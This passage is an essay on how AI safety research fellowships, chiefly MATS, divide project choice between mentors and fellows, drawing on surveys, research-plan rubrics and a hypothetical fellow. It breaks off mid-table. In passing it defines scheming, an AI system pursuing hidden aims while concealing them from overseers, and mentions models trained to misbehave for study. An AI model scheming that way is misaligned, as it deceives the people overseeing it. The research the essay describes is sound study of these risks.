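# How AI safety fellowships give fellows ownership of their research problems

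## What does it mean for a fellow to own a research problem?

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is young, and many people who want to work in it come from mathematics, physics, software engineering or policy and have never done safety research. Fellowships are a common way for them to start. Fellows receive a stipend and spend a few months doing research under a mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises the project and usually helps select the fellow.

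A fellow's project usually comes out of the mentor's existing research agenda, so a fellow can spend three months working hard on a problem that somebody else picked, for reasons that somebody else worked out. The programs nonetheless want fellows to become independent researchers. How much a fellowship helps them do so depends partly on problem ownership, which is the share of decisions about a research problem that the fellow makes.

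### How a fellowship runs

MATS is a large and well-documented example. It started in late 2021 and took the name ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, so its older documents call fellows "scholars". It works mainly from Berkeley and London, and counted 631 alumni by August 2026. Its mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at nonprofits including Redwood Research.

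Applicants first choose one or more tracks, broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who advance then apply to streams within the tracks. A stream is a group of fellows working on a shared research agenda under a mentor or team of mentors. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, and applicants can apply to as many streams as they like. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and roughly 120 got offers.

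The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS (2026), fellow and mentor typically settle the project's scope together in the early weeks. They then meet for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles but does not direct the science. About halfway through, fellows have traditionally submitted a research plan covering the risk the work addresses, the planned work, and a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce that risk. At the end they present their results at a symposium. They can then apply for an extension phase, currently 6 to 12 months of funded research with less supervision. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for the extension.

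Fellows usually work 40 hours a week and spend one of those hours meeting with their mentor, so they make many decisions themselves, whether or not anyone planned it. Their ownership of the problem depends on which decisions these are.

### Five decisions

A researcher first chooses a problem and then frames it, which determines what would count as an answer. Someone who wants to know whether language models deceive the people overseeing them could ask how often it happens, which kinds of training cause it, or whether a monitoring system would detect it, and each question leads to a different paper. Someone also has to choose the experiments, data and analysis. Eventually a result disappoints, and someone has to decide whether to run a better experiment, ask a different question or stop. The final decision is what to work on next, which is easy to forget because it often comes after the program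 has ended.

People who study research careers have divided autonomy along similar lines for decades. *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab* (Bailyn, 1984) separates strategic autonomy, the freedom to set one's own research agenda, from operational autonomy, the freedom to decide how to work on a problem once somebody has set it. Choosing a problem and choosing the next one are strategic decisions, and choosing methods is operational. Framing and changing course can be either, because a small reframing looks like a choice of method but a large one amounts to a new problem. This is a good reason to distinguish five decisions instead of two.

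Bailyn asked 18 professionals in the research lab of a consumer products company to rate their own strategic and operational autonomy. Seven reported more operational than strategic autonomy, five reported the reverse, and six reported equal levels. The two ratings were positively correlated (0.48). Bailyn argued that people do best at the start of a career with little strategic autonomy and a lot of operational autonomy. Many labs did the opposite. Managers gave recruits no clear assignment, out of respect for their supposed independence, and then made them collect signatures for every detail. One scientist complained that it was possible to "do a perfect job and still be a flop" because it had been the wrong job.

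The sample is small, and Bailyn called the data preliminary. The setting also matters, because in two labs where she interviewed 30 people in depth, only five wanted the academic freedom to choose their own problems, and their employers wanted results that would help sell products. A fellowship meant to train people who set research directions has reason to depart from her advice, though perhaps not in the first week.

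Some mentors divide the decisions just as she recommended. In one MATS stream on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors write, "We will assign the project direction; scholars will have significant tactical freedom."

Suppose a fellow, Ruth, joins a stream of this sort. Before applications opened, her mentor decided that the group would measure how well language models repair security holes in old company software. Without being told to, Ruth picks the software and the holes, writes the code that runs the models, decides how many attempts each model gets, and works out how to score a repair that closes the hole but breaks something else. In week four the scores look too good, and she finds that the models had probably seen many of the published repairs in training. She decides on her own to throw those cases out and plant new holes.

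By week six Ruth doubts the problem itself. After talking to people who defend company networks, she thinks that good repairs already exist for most security holes but companies are slow to install them. She thinks it would be more useful to test whether a model can install a repair without taking the business offline. When she raises this at the weekly meeting, her mentor hears her out but says no, because two other fellows are building on her code and the paper needs the repair results. When the program ends, the mentor suggests extending the benchmark to more programming languages, and Ruth agrees.

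Ruth had nearly complete control over her methods, including her test set, but she could not change her question, and her next project was already defined when she received it. Choosing her stream gave her some say, but only among problems that mentors offered. The mentor may well have been right, since week six of a short program is a bad time to start again. Still, a year later she would have had very little practice at deciding what her field should work on next.

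### Projects and agendas

Ruth has a project, while her mentor has a research agenda, which is a connected set of questions with a reason for pursuing them. The agenda continues after any one project ends. If the benchmark fails, Ruth's project is over, but her mentor learns something about which benchmark to try next.

To outsiders, a project is often the most visible part of a research agenda. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), collected projects and streams from four programs (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and used each project to study the agenda of the senior researcher behind it. Garg adds that fellowship projects differ from the agendas themselves, being "more like a bet than a menu". That seems right, and it means that working on one project teaches a fellow little about why the mentor chose it or which other projects the mentor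 turned down.

The time scales also differ. In 2026, MATS announced a separate residency for experienced researchers who want to pursue ambitious agendas with a high degree of independence. It offered 6 to 24 months of support, and MATS observed that the hardest problems often need years of concentrated effort. One of the residency's tracks is for founding new agendas or organizations, and MATS discourages anyone "seeking to join or extend an existing research agenda". A fellow who enters a stream does join an existing agenda. After 12 weeks, it is reasonable to hope that the fellow has begun to make the kinds of decisions that go into building an agenda, but not to expect a finished one.

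### Why programs select around mentors

MATS picks its mentors first and then selects fellows to the mentors' specifications, an arrangement it calls a "chain of trust". For the Winter 2024-25 program, twelve advisors from research nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the mentor candidates. The successful candidates selected fellows, who often chose the specific project. MATS staff oversee each step, but they are not experts in every branch of the field and do not need to be.

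The main argument for letting mentors choose their fellows is that, as MATS wrote after its Winter 2023-24 program, "mentors are the best judge of contributors to their research projects". Mentors do apply their own standards. In that cohort, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% with one mentor to 33% with another. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show their progress. The argument is persuasive for choosing contributors to a mentor's projects, but a mentor who selects for that could pass over an applicant who would rather dispute the agenda than help with it.

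The other reason is mentor time, which MATS called "our limiting constraint". In a survey that winter, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects. MATS therefore preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. A year later, the program had plenty of willing mentors but too few places. MATS reported that 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows for Winter 2024-25, when it expected to take about 80. Each mentor's time is still scarce, though, and this is the shortage that fellows notice.

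Funding has the same effect, because the number of fellows MATS can support depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that cohort's mentors. In 2026 MATS relieved mentors of some work by screening applicants centrally, but according to *MATS fellow selection*, the streams still ranked the applicants who reached the last stage.

### Why programs also want independence

MATS regards mentorship as compatible with independence. With few exceptions, it has turned away fellows without a mentor, and it explained in a comment thread that mentors' knowledge helps in "bootstrapping strong, original researchers". On this view, fellows work on someone else's agenda to learn how to develop their own.

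In 2023 MATS responded to critics who feared that training programs would fill the field with people who defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. MATS said it encouraged fellows to "own" their projects and to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor sees the problem without taking the mentor's word for it. It pointed to the required research plan, the time fellows spend with peers from other streams, and several fellows who had switched mentors when their interests diverged. The response shows that MATS took the concern seriously, but it mainly describes what MATS intended, with only a few examples of what fellows did.

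Fellows' ability to choose problems also matters to the field as a whole. MATS describes its choice of mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets", because some agendas won't work. It also noted that a program of about 60 fellows could accidentally steer the field, which it estimated had about 500 technical researchers. If fellows can only continue what their mentors began, whoever picks the mentors also largely picks the field's future questions. Letting fellows choose their own problems reduces that risk somewhat. MATS also hopes that some fellows will found organizations or work alone, and they can't do either for long without deciding what to work on.

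Mentors have more mixed motives. Many want to help new researchers but also hope for progress on their own projects, and a fellow who spends three weeks questioning a project's premise contributes little to that progress.

MATS says that it selects and develops fellows along three dimensions. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist area, with enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations and agendas, a stock of tools from different subfields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is judgment about direction and strategy. It covers which questions or sub-questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and present findings, how to weigh risks such as making AI more capable, and when to stop or change direction. (An earlier version, from 2023, had "epistemology"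 in the third place, with more stress on identifying the threat that the research should address.)

The strategic decisions require taste, but a fellow can have taste without having the authority to make those decisions. Ruth may have had excellent taste when she doubted the value of another repair benchmark, but she couldn't act on her doubt. A fellow who is free to choose a problem may also choose badly. The definition of taste is loose enough to include picking good sub-questions within a problem that a mentor has fixed. Ruth did that all summer, and a mentor could honestly rate her taste highly without ever having seen her choose a problem.

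### What evidence there is

Program documents, including mentors' descriptions of their streams, are good evidence of who is meant to decide what, but weaker evidence of what happens during the program. Surveys of fellows and mentors are better evidence of that. MATS has asked how projects were chosen and has had fellows rate their own research taste before and after the program. But the answers may be biased, because mentors who rate fellows often have a stake in the work, and fellows who want an extension need their mentor's endorsement.

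In Winter 2023-24, ten MATS alumni graded fellows' research plans, and people at the symposium scored their talks. A good plan for an assigned problem can earn a high grade, so the grade reflects how well a fellow reasons about a project more than who chose it.

*MATS fellow selection* gives some reason to be careful with all these numbers, though it is unsigned and needs some care itself. It found that mentors' ratings of separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, with a single overall impression accounting for 60 to 70% of the variation. A high score for taste may therefore mean little more than that the mentor liked working with the fellow. Scores on written plans correlated only weakly with the mentors' ratings.

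Alumni surveys cover the longest period, but the same analysis found that they over-represent people who are doing well and still feel attached to the program. They also tend to count jobs. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. An alumnus who spends years carrying out a former mentor's agenda counts the same towards that figure as one who has started a new agenda.

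## Who chooses the project when a mentor leads the stream?

Ruth's mentor chose her research question before she applied. Other mentors leave more of the choice open, and many stream descriptions explain how the mentor and fellow will pick a project. For Winter 2023-24, MATS also added notes on "personal fit" to its mentor descriptions to help applicants avoid a bad match, since some mentors were much more hands-off than others.

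### Five arrangements

Some mentors assign a direction and let the fellow decide how to pursue it, as Ruth's did. Others draw up a short list, and the fellow picks from it after they discuss which project would suit. In a large stream, several mentors may pitch projects to a group of fellows, who try some of them out before stating a preference. Some fellows and mentors work out the question together, starting from a conversation instead of a finished proposal. Fellows with wide latitude come up with the project themselves, and the mentor has to agree to it.

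The table sorts eight streams from the Autumn 2026 program into these classes, using the project-selection statements that MATS published for applicants.

| Arrangement | Streams | How the fellow gets a project |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned direction | Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks; science of scheming | Mentors set the direction, and fellows work out the details |
| Choice from a list | Physical defenses against engineered pathogens; modeling of pandemic interventions | Mentors offer a short list and discuss fit; the modeling mentor also welcomes fellows' own ideas |
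| Pitches and a trial | Anthropic | Fellows hear pitches, test projects for about a week and submit preferences |
| Joint shaping | AI forecasting and governance; Alignment Research Center | Mentor and fellow talk through ideas; at the Alignment Research Center, its research goals also count |
| Wide latitude | AI for biosecurity | Fellow picks a project, possibly outside the mentor's themes, if the mentor agrees |

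("Scheming" here means that an AI system pursues aims of its own while hiding them from the people overseeing it. The Alignment Research Center is a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave.)

The table covers only some of the program's streams, and three of the eight are about biosecurity, so it can't show how common each arrangement is. It also lists policies that mentors wrote before they knew who the fellows would be.

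The order reflects who picks the project, but a fellow's share of the later decisions may not follow the same order. The mentors of the scheming stream set the direction, but they told applicants that they didn't yet know exactly what the project would look like in September, so a fellow who joins them could end up doing much of the framing. The stream on physical defenses starts from a list, but its mentors want people who will contact companies, build prototypes and change course when the findings justify it. Ruth, who wanted to change course in week six, might have had a better chance of doing so there.

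Joint shaping is the hardest class to define, because "we will talk through project ideas" can mean almost anything. Two streams from Summer 2026 show the range. In one, on agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and when people can trust them), the mentor planned to explain the current state of his research, ask what interested the fellows, and settle on a topic by week 2. In the other, Arthur Conmy also promised to talk through ideas, but he said in advice published by MATS that he liked to be closely involved and found it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone to work fast. A fellow who hoped to bring their own question to his stream might have found that he already had firm views about the next step.

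Wide latitude has a drawback too. The mentor for AI and biosecurity lets a fellow try several projects in the first week and is open to unlisted ideas, provided that the choice is "both useful and viable". But this mentor, whose background is in biosecurity, epidemiology and research policy, gives strategic advice in two half-hour meetings a week and says "I will not debug code." The fellow has to manage the technical work alone. The arrangement would suit an experienced engineer who wants to work on pandemics much better than someone still learning to run experiments.

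Some programs generally let fellows choose their projects. *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026), from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes its seasonal fellowships as a chance for fellows to do a project "of their choice" under a supervisor. At MATS, who chooses the project depends on the stream.

### Pitches and a trial week

The Anthropic stream is a coalition of mentors, and one application covers all of them. They work on many topics, including AI control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) and model organisms (models trained to misbehave so researchers can study the results).

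The program opens with a pitch session. According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations presented projects they would be excited to work on in Summer 2026. Fellows then get about a week to "derisk and trial" the ones that interest them. Derisking a project means checking early for problems that would make it fail, such as a model that never shows the behavior being studied or an experiment that is too expensive to run. At the end of the week, fellows submit their preferences, and the organizers assign them to projects from week 2. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at its key milestones.

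Fellows can also pitch projects. Every project needs a primary mentor, though, so a fellow with an idea presumably has to persuade a mentor to adopt it.

A trial week gives fellows enough time to find out whether a project can work, but usually not whether the problem matters. Suppose Ruth had joined this stream, heard her mentor pitch the repair benchmark, and noticed after three days of trying it that the scores looked too good. She could have told the mentor and ranked another project first. In her own stream, she discovered this in week four, when she could only patch the test set. Her larger doubt came from talking to people who defend company networks, and she probably would not have got that far in a week while also trying two other projects.

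Even so, a fellow who tests three projects and ranks them for herself has to judge which question most deserves three months of work, which Ruth never had to do. She can base that judgment partly on evidence she gathered herself, although mentors still propose most of the questions and the organizers still make the final match.

Anthropic also runs a separate four-month fellowship, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. According to Anthropic, mentors in this program also pitch ideas, and fellows "choose and shape" a project in close collaboration with them. The project has to fit Anthropic's overall research priorities, so a fellow who thought those priorities were mistaken would have to make that case elsewhere. The aim is a public output such as a paper.

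Neel Nanda's interpretability stream has used a much longer trial. MATS reports that for Winter 2023-24, Nanda admitted 30 people to a remote training phase of about a month, and ten went on to the main program. The trainees watched Nanda do research, read papers together, programmed in pairs and brainstormed open problems. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda decided whom to keep mainly based on the sprint, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects in the main program. MATS doesn't say who chose the sprint problems, but the brainstorming sessions suggest that trainees had some say.

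The two trials create different incentives. A fellow in the Anthropic stream already has a place and can report that a promising project won't work without risking it, whereas Nanda's trainees were still competing for places. A pair who discovered during the sprint that their problem made no sense might have learned more than anyone else but had less to show for it, so trainees had reason to prefer problems that would produce a visible result in two weeks. A long trial also takes a lot of time, and two-thirds of the trainees did not continue with Nanda. Their time may not have been wasted, since 14 others audited the training knowing that they could not advance. In Summer 2026, Conmy planned to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda could not take.

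### Less choice for beginners

Several mentors have given more experienced fellows more freedom to choose their projects. MATS's *AI Oversight + Control*, an older set of mentor descriptions, includes three examples. David Lindner of Google DeepMind wanted most fellows to choose from a list of fairly concrete projects, but would consider proposals from those who had already led machine learning research successfully. Ethan Perez of Anthropic asked fellows to score their interest in several projects and then matched them to one, with more flexibility for those who had led at least two projects. Erik Jenner, then a PhD student at Berkeley, let anyone pitch an idea but warned of "a high bar". His own list was looser than the other mentors', and he and the fellow would develop the chosen idea together.

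Lindner's reason for the rule was that fellows who take a ready-made project start the technical work sooner and typically finish with better results. Perez described carrying out a well-scoped project as a first step into research. Perez also put two to four full-time people on every project, and Lindner preferred several equal contributors, so a newcomer who wanted to pursue their own question under either mentor would have needed to recruit colleagues in the first days of the program.

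These reasons are good if the goal is a finished paper, but weaker if the goal is a researcher who can choose problems. In the public discussion of MATS's Summer 2023 program, one reader observed that a fellow might produce excellent work because the mentor handed over ready-to-go projects, without learning to form new ideas or decide between directions. MATS agreed that the two goals sometimes conflict. It expected most of its impact to come from what fellows did later, and said that some mentors played down research output and encouraged fellows to change projects often to develop better taste.

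Mentors disagree about teaching, and no program seems to have tested the matter by giving similar fellows different amounts of choice. Lindner's claim about better results is plausible, but it rests on a mentor's experience and concerns results at the end of the program. Making choice depend on experience is also awkward, because newcomers, who have had no practice at choosing problems, are given another list, while someone who has led two projects has probably had some practice already.

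More experienced fellows don't always get more freedom to choose a project. The OpenAI stream is for fellows with strong research ability and technical judgment who can carry out a substantial project during the fellowship. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* says most fellows will work with one or two mentors on something that fits those mentors' ongoing research. It lists 18 tentative mentors and gives example projects, such as a system that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for extra permissions. The stream matches fellows to mentors by fit, and a specific interest shared with one or two mentors counts for more than a broad interest in safety. Fellows therefore make much of their choice when they apply, by deciding which mentors' work to show an interest in.

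### How much control fellows reported

MATS asked its 60 Summer 2023 fellows how much control they had over their research direction. About a quarter said they had "total creative control". Another quarter had picked from a list or received an assigned project, and the other half fell in between.

Those answers may partly reflect how mentors selected the fellows, which often involved demanding questions about the mentor's own subject. A fellow chosen this way may already want to do what the mentor would have suggested, and could honestly report total control without having considered anything far from the mentor's agenda. The fellows who reported complete freedom may also have worked for only a few of the 15 mentors.

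The same survey asked how involved mentors were in the details. About half the fellows said their mentor discussed only high-level matters, and the other half said theirs engaged more with implementation. In Bailyn's terms, the first question was mostly about strategic autonomy and this one about operational autonomy. MATS did not publish the two sets of answers together, so we can't tell how many fellows had a free choice of problem but close supervision of the experiments, or how many, like Ruth, had the opposite.

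For Winter 2023-24, MATS reported that mentors most commonly helped "shape" their fellows' research. Some took more control by assigning topics or offering a list. The survey used different categories from the previous summer's, so the two can't show whether fellows gained or lost control.

The winter cohort may have settled on projects more quickly. The number of fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career rose over the summer program but fell over the winter program. MATS took this to mean that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of changing direction repeatedly, and said that this matched what staff had seen. This evidence is indirect, and different fellows or mentors could explain it equally well. But it fits the disagreement among mentors, since a fellow who drops two projects to develop better taste has less time to write a paper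 about the third.

Both surveys date from when MATS was much smaller. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, twice the fellows and more than six times the mentors of Summer 2023. MATS now describes joint scoping as typical, which sounds like the old middle category, but it gives no percentages. The 2023 figures are a poor guide to how fellows choose projects today because so many mentors now pitch jointly in large streams.

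### Do mentors' menus fix what the field studies?

Mentors' agendas shape what newcomers study, so readers of MATS's Summer 2023 results questioned the mix of projects. About a third of that cohort's final projects involved demonstrations of dangerous behavior or evaluations, which test what a model can or will do. About a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations step by step.

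One reader thought that this partly confirmed a fear of "Goodhart-ing", which means pursuing a measure of success at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. Evaluations and interpretability give quick feedback and results that outsiders can recognize. The reader worried that the program was neglecting more speculative agendas, which may offer neither for years.

MATS replied that it had intended this distribution. It mainly supported work on AI systems similar to existing ones, and it believed that projects that often "touch reality" usually have the highest expected value. As a hedge, it also backed speculative agendas, which that summer included agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and an early form of activation engineering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by altering its internal signals as it runs.

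Another reader asked what shares would have looked healthy, and the critic guessed perhaps half as much or less, especially for evaluations. By then the two sides disagreed about the value of particular agendas, which a count of projects can't settle. MATS's portfolio argument can't settle it either, because it supports holding some speculative bets but doesn't establish how many. MATS also acknowledged that funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors.

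MATS also pointed out that, despite a broad call for mentors, it had turned down only about two people. The streams on offer in 2023 therefore mostly reflected who volunteered. By Winter 2024-25, they reflected MATS's choices much more, since it accepted 38 of the 87 people who applied to mentor. Acceptance varied a good deal by subject. MATS took seven of the 24 applicants in interpretability, the subject with the most applicants, and 11 of the 18 in oversight and control.

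MATS had planned a shift of this kind. After Winter 2023-24, when 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability, it decided that the subject was overrepresented and planned to support more work on oversight and control. It aimed to reduce interpretability's share to 35% for Summer 2024. In Winter 2024-25, 23% of fellows had a mentor in the interpretability track. The last figure is based on mentors' tracks and the others on the research itself, so the real drop may have been smaller. Interpretability was the most popular subject among prospective mentors and applicants when MATS decided to reduce its share, so fellows' work appears to have changed because the program chose different mentors, as the critics' argument would predict.

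MATS did try to offer fellows a varied choice of research. Its rule of thumb was to accept any mentor whom the advisors rated 7 out of 10 or higher, then add some rated between 5 and 7 to diversify the research. The additions were partly meant to offset any bias among the advisors, only one of whom worked on agent foundations. For neglected subjects, MATS gave extra weight to advisors who specialized in them. That winter, 13% of fellows joined the agency track, which included agent foundations, cooperative AI and research on how AI systems could learn human values.

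The advisors are still a weak point. After readers complained that they couldn't check the process from summary statistics, MATS published the names of ten of the twelve. At least four of the ten, including Nanda and Perez, had been MATS mentors themselves. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But even an honest researcher can find agendas close to their own the most convincing. If established mentors help choose new mentors, who then choose fellows and often write the project lists, anyone proposing an unusual question has to persuade several people who didn't think of it.

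A program can't offer a project that nobody will supervise. When critics asked for more work on AI governance, MATS said that it had approached 25 researchers in that area before its 2024-25 programs and that seven had expressed interest. MATS had 15 mentors covering about a dozen agendas in Summer 2023 and planned to have 100 mentors in Summer 2026. In Autumn 2026 it added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organizations. The number of agendas has probably grown more slowly than the number of mentors, because many of the new mentors work on similar problems. Almost all of the 18 mentors at OpenAI, for example, list the same five research areas.

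A mentor's menu of projects may influence what fellows work on for years after the program. In a discussion of the Winter 2023-24 program, Nanda said that fellows often, though not always, want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS. That was one mentor's impression, but Nanda had supervised many fellows. If fellows instead moved on to whatever interested them, the field would lose only a few months of each fellow's time to a narrow menu.

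MATS's statistics aren't enough to describe the whole field, because a subject missing from one program may be common in another. Garg's collection of projects from four fellowships is useful here because Garg labeled each project by research theme to see where the field was investing in new researchers.

Counting public listings is the right way to study what mentors offer. To study what fellows work on, a researcher also needs to know how many places each listing has. In Winter 2023-24, Nanda had ten fellows, while other mentors had one or two. The researcher also needs some record of the projects fellows proposed themselves, since a fellow with wide latitude may spend the whole program on a question no mentor listed.

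## What does a written research plan add?

Even when a mentor has chosen the problem, a program can ask the fellow to defend it in writing, as MATS has done with its midway research plan. Fellows then have to work out, in their own words, why the project is worth doing, though the plan gives them no new authority over it.

### What fellows write

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) instructed Summer 2024 fellows to write two to five pages. MATS expected this to take five to eight hours and let teams submit a single plan. Fellows began with a one-line description and a short abstract, then gave a threat model (an account of how advanced AI could cause serious harm) or a risk factor that makes such harm more likely. The rest covered their theory of change, the work they would do during the program, and what they would do afterwards if that work succeeded.

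Graders mark the plan out of 100:

| Part | Points | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | Reasons to think that the work could reduce the risk, that it is feasible, and that others are neglecting it |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable route from the research to a lower risk, with the main assumptions, likely failures and possible harms |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Specific, measurable work that fits the time and resources, with a timeline and some idea of what happens if it fails |

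Under theory of change, graders also reward "reasoning transparency", which means setting out an argument so that readers can see where the author is unsure.

*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for requiring a written research plan: to help fellows get better at research strategy, to give MATS evidence for deciding whom to admit to the extension, and to make fellows' next grant proposals easier to write. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans that summer.

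By 2024, MATS had modeled the research plan on its idea of a perfect application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports a lot of AI safety research. MATS wanted fellows to evaluate their projects critically, but also to learn to "persuasively and tactfully explain the importance of your research" to funders. These aims can conflict, because a fellow who decides in week six that the project isn't worth doing will struggle to write a persuasive case for it.

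### Ruth writes a plan

Ruth began to doubt the value of her repair benchmark in week six, about when a research plan would be due. Suppose she has to write one for the project her mentor chose.

She starts with the threat model. "AI makes hacking easier" is too vague, so she writes that criminals can use language models to find security holes in old company software faster than companies fix them. She argues that this matters because hospitals and factories rely on such software, and that the benchmark is feasible because she has already built most of it. She adds that other groups have mostly measured how well models attack systems, not how well they repair them. Her mentor probably thought about this before the program began but may never have explained it to her. To finish the page, she has to ask or work it out herself.

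For the theory of change, Ruth writes down each step between her paper and a safer world. The benchmark shows which models repair old software reliably, AI companies use the scores to improve their models, other companies use those models to fix their software, and criminals find fewer holes. Writing this out helps her see that the chain depends on companies lacking good repairs, which her interviews gave her reason to doubt. Graders look for key assumptions, so she has a reason to include this one. She also has to consider whether the work could do harm. Someone could use her planted holes to train a model to attack, so she decides to keep half of them private.

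In the final part, she commits to testing four models on 120 holes by week nine and drafting the paper by week eleven. If the scores are too close to rank the models, she will drop the ranking and report which kinds of repair fail. Deciding this in advance will make it harder for her to explain away a disappointing result in week ten.

Ruth has now decided which threat her work addresses, what her results need to show, what could make them useless, and what she would do if that happened. A mentor who sees her for an hour a week might have decided these things for her, or never raised them. But she hasn't decided whether to do the project. She could disclose the doubtful assumption, collect most of the points, and carry on as before.

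The rubric gives Ruth little reason to go further. In its instructions, MATS asks fellows to choose a project in consultation with their mentor and to justify choosing "this project in particular", but the rubric has no line for comparing it with alternatives. Ruth could describe her other idea, about installing repairs, in the outline of future work. That outline has no points of its own either, but it would show her idea to her mentor and perhaps a funder. When her mentor later suggested extending the benchmark, they would have had another written proposal to discuss.

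Ruth may also be reluctant to state her doubts strongly. MATS told fellows to assume their mentor would read the plan and consider it when evaluating them. The mentor's evaluation mattered most for admission to the extension, so she has a reason to mention the weak assumption only briefly and politely.

The deadline also makes it harder to act on the plan. By week six, other fellows depend on Ruth's code. She could change her project more easily if the plan were due in week two, but she wouldn't have done her interviews yet. MATS promised feedback only by the end of the summer program, so the graders' comments might come too late to affect the project, though it encouraged fellows to show drafts to other people before submitting them. For the following winter, MATS (2024) told applicants that the plan would guide their work for the rest of the program, which suggests that it expected most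 fellows to stay with the project they had described.

### What the grades show

In Summer 2023, the average grade was 74 out of 100. Rocket and colleagues reported that fellows tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better describing their planned research. In Winter 2023-24, MATS reported a median of 76. The section medians were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for both the theory of change and planned activities.

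The summer pattern is what we would expect from fellows who control their methods but inherit their problems. They had spent weeks thinking about experiments and probably had less practice at explaining why the experiments mattered. The winter fellows did as well on theory of change as on planning. This may be progress, but the two cohorts are hard to compare because MATS had revised the assignment, different people did the grading, and the summer figure is an average while the winter figure is a median.

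MATS concluded from the winter grades that most fellows "can effectively formulate and present a research plan". That seems fair, but the fellows may have had this skill before they arrived, since mentors chose them from 429 applicants. To measure what they learned at MATS, someone would have to grade a plan from each fellow's first week in the same way.

Some of the lower grades may reflect a lack of effort. According to Rocket and colleagues, some fellows neglected the plan because they didn't intend to apply for the extension, or because they already had funding and didn't expect the plan to matter much. Some mentors told their fellows to put research first. That advice is reasonable if the plan is just paperwork, but harder to defend if the program wants fellows to learn to justify a research direction. The plan takes about a day, and it may be the only time all summer that anyone asks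 them to do this in writing.

Fellows' own ratings suggest that theory of change is difficult to teach. At the end of Summer 2023, they rated their improvement in developing one at 5.9 out of 10, compared with about 7 for adjusting a research direction independently and 7.2 for technical skills. In Winter 2023-24, fellows rated their theories of change before and after the program. The average rise was 1.25 points on a ten-point scale, the smallest gain among the four abilities MATS asked about. Theory of change accounts for 40% of the plan's grade, so these results are a little disappointing.

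More encouragingly, fellows in the summer survey who credited less of MATS's value to their mentors tended to report more improvement in theory of change. Rocket and colleagues took this to suggest that other parts of the program had helped. The plan may have helped, but so may the workshop on theories of change or conversations with other fellows.

### Grants

Fellows became much more confident about writing grant proposals. In Summer 2023, 70% felt unconfident or very unconfident at the start, and 80% felt confident or very confident by the end. In Winter 2023-24, the figures were 69% and 82%.

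Many of the winter fellows then reused parts of their plans in real applications. Forty-two applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue their research in the extension, and 30 (71%) received it. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the fund approved 159 of 672 applications (23.7%) over those 11 months, excluding those it rejected at first glance.

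The difference is large, but most of it probably has little to do with the plan. The fellows had already passed a selection process that accepted 15% of applicants. They had spent weeks on their projects, and experienced researchers could vouch for them. The fund's other applicants sought money for a wide range of projects, including YouTube videos and biosecurity research. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, had also held a workshop at MATS to explain how the fund made decisions. The fund's standards also changed during the period and were strictest around September 2023, before the winter program began.

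MATS required every fellow to write a plan, so it had no comparison group. It attributed the improvement in grant writing to both the revised plan and the workshops on theories of change and grant applications. It thought group discussions of AI safety strategy might also have helped. Confidence may also have risen because fellows had ten more weeks of research experience. To isolate the plan's effect, MATS could have asked fellows how confident they were just before and just after writing it, or changed the order of the plan and the workshops for some of them.

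Better proposals didn't solve fellows' funding problems. By the end of MATS's winter program, fellows reported grant writing as their smallest career obstacle, but funding had become a bigger one. MATS concluded that grant writing was not the main barrier to getting grants.

Even if the plan helps fellows win grants, that is only indirect evidence of ownership of their research problems. A grant can let a researcher work on their own questions, but a fellow can also win one by making a good case for the mentor's next project.

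### Do good plans predict good research?

*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compares plan grades with mentors' ratings and later publications to test whether fellows with better plans also did better on those measures. SRP and FRP stand for "Scholar Research Plan" and "Final Research Plan", the names MATS used in different cohorts.

The analysis comes from the same unsigned site as *MATS fellow selection*. The site dates from May 2026, contains 31 analyses, and is separate from MATS's own website. Its writer probably works for or with MATS, since the site draws on application records, mentor evaluations and plan reviews that outsiders would not normally have, and makes first-person recommendations for the next round of selection. That is a good reason to take the numbers seriously, but not to treat the recommendations as MATS policy.

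The rubrics differed between cohorts, so the analysis uses rank correlations within each cohort. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank fellows in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and -1 when they are opposite.

| Cohort | Plan grade and mentor rating | Plan grade and having any publication | Plan grade and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
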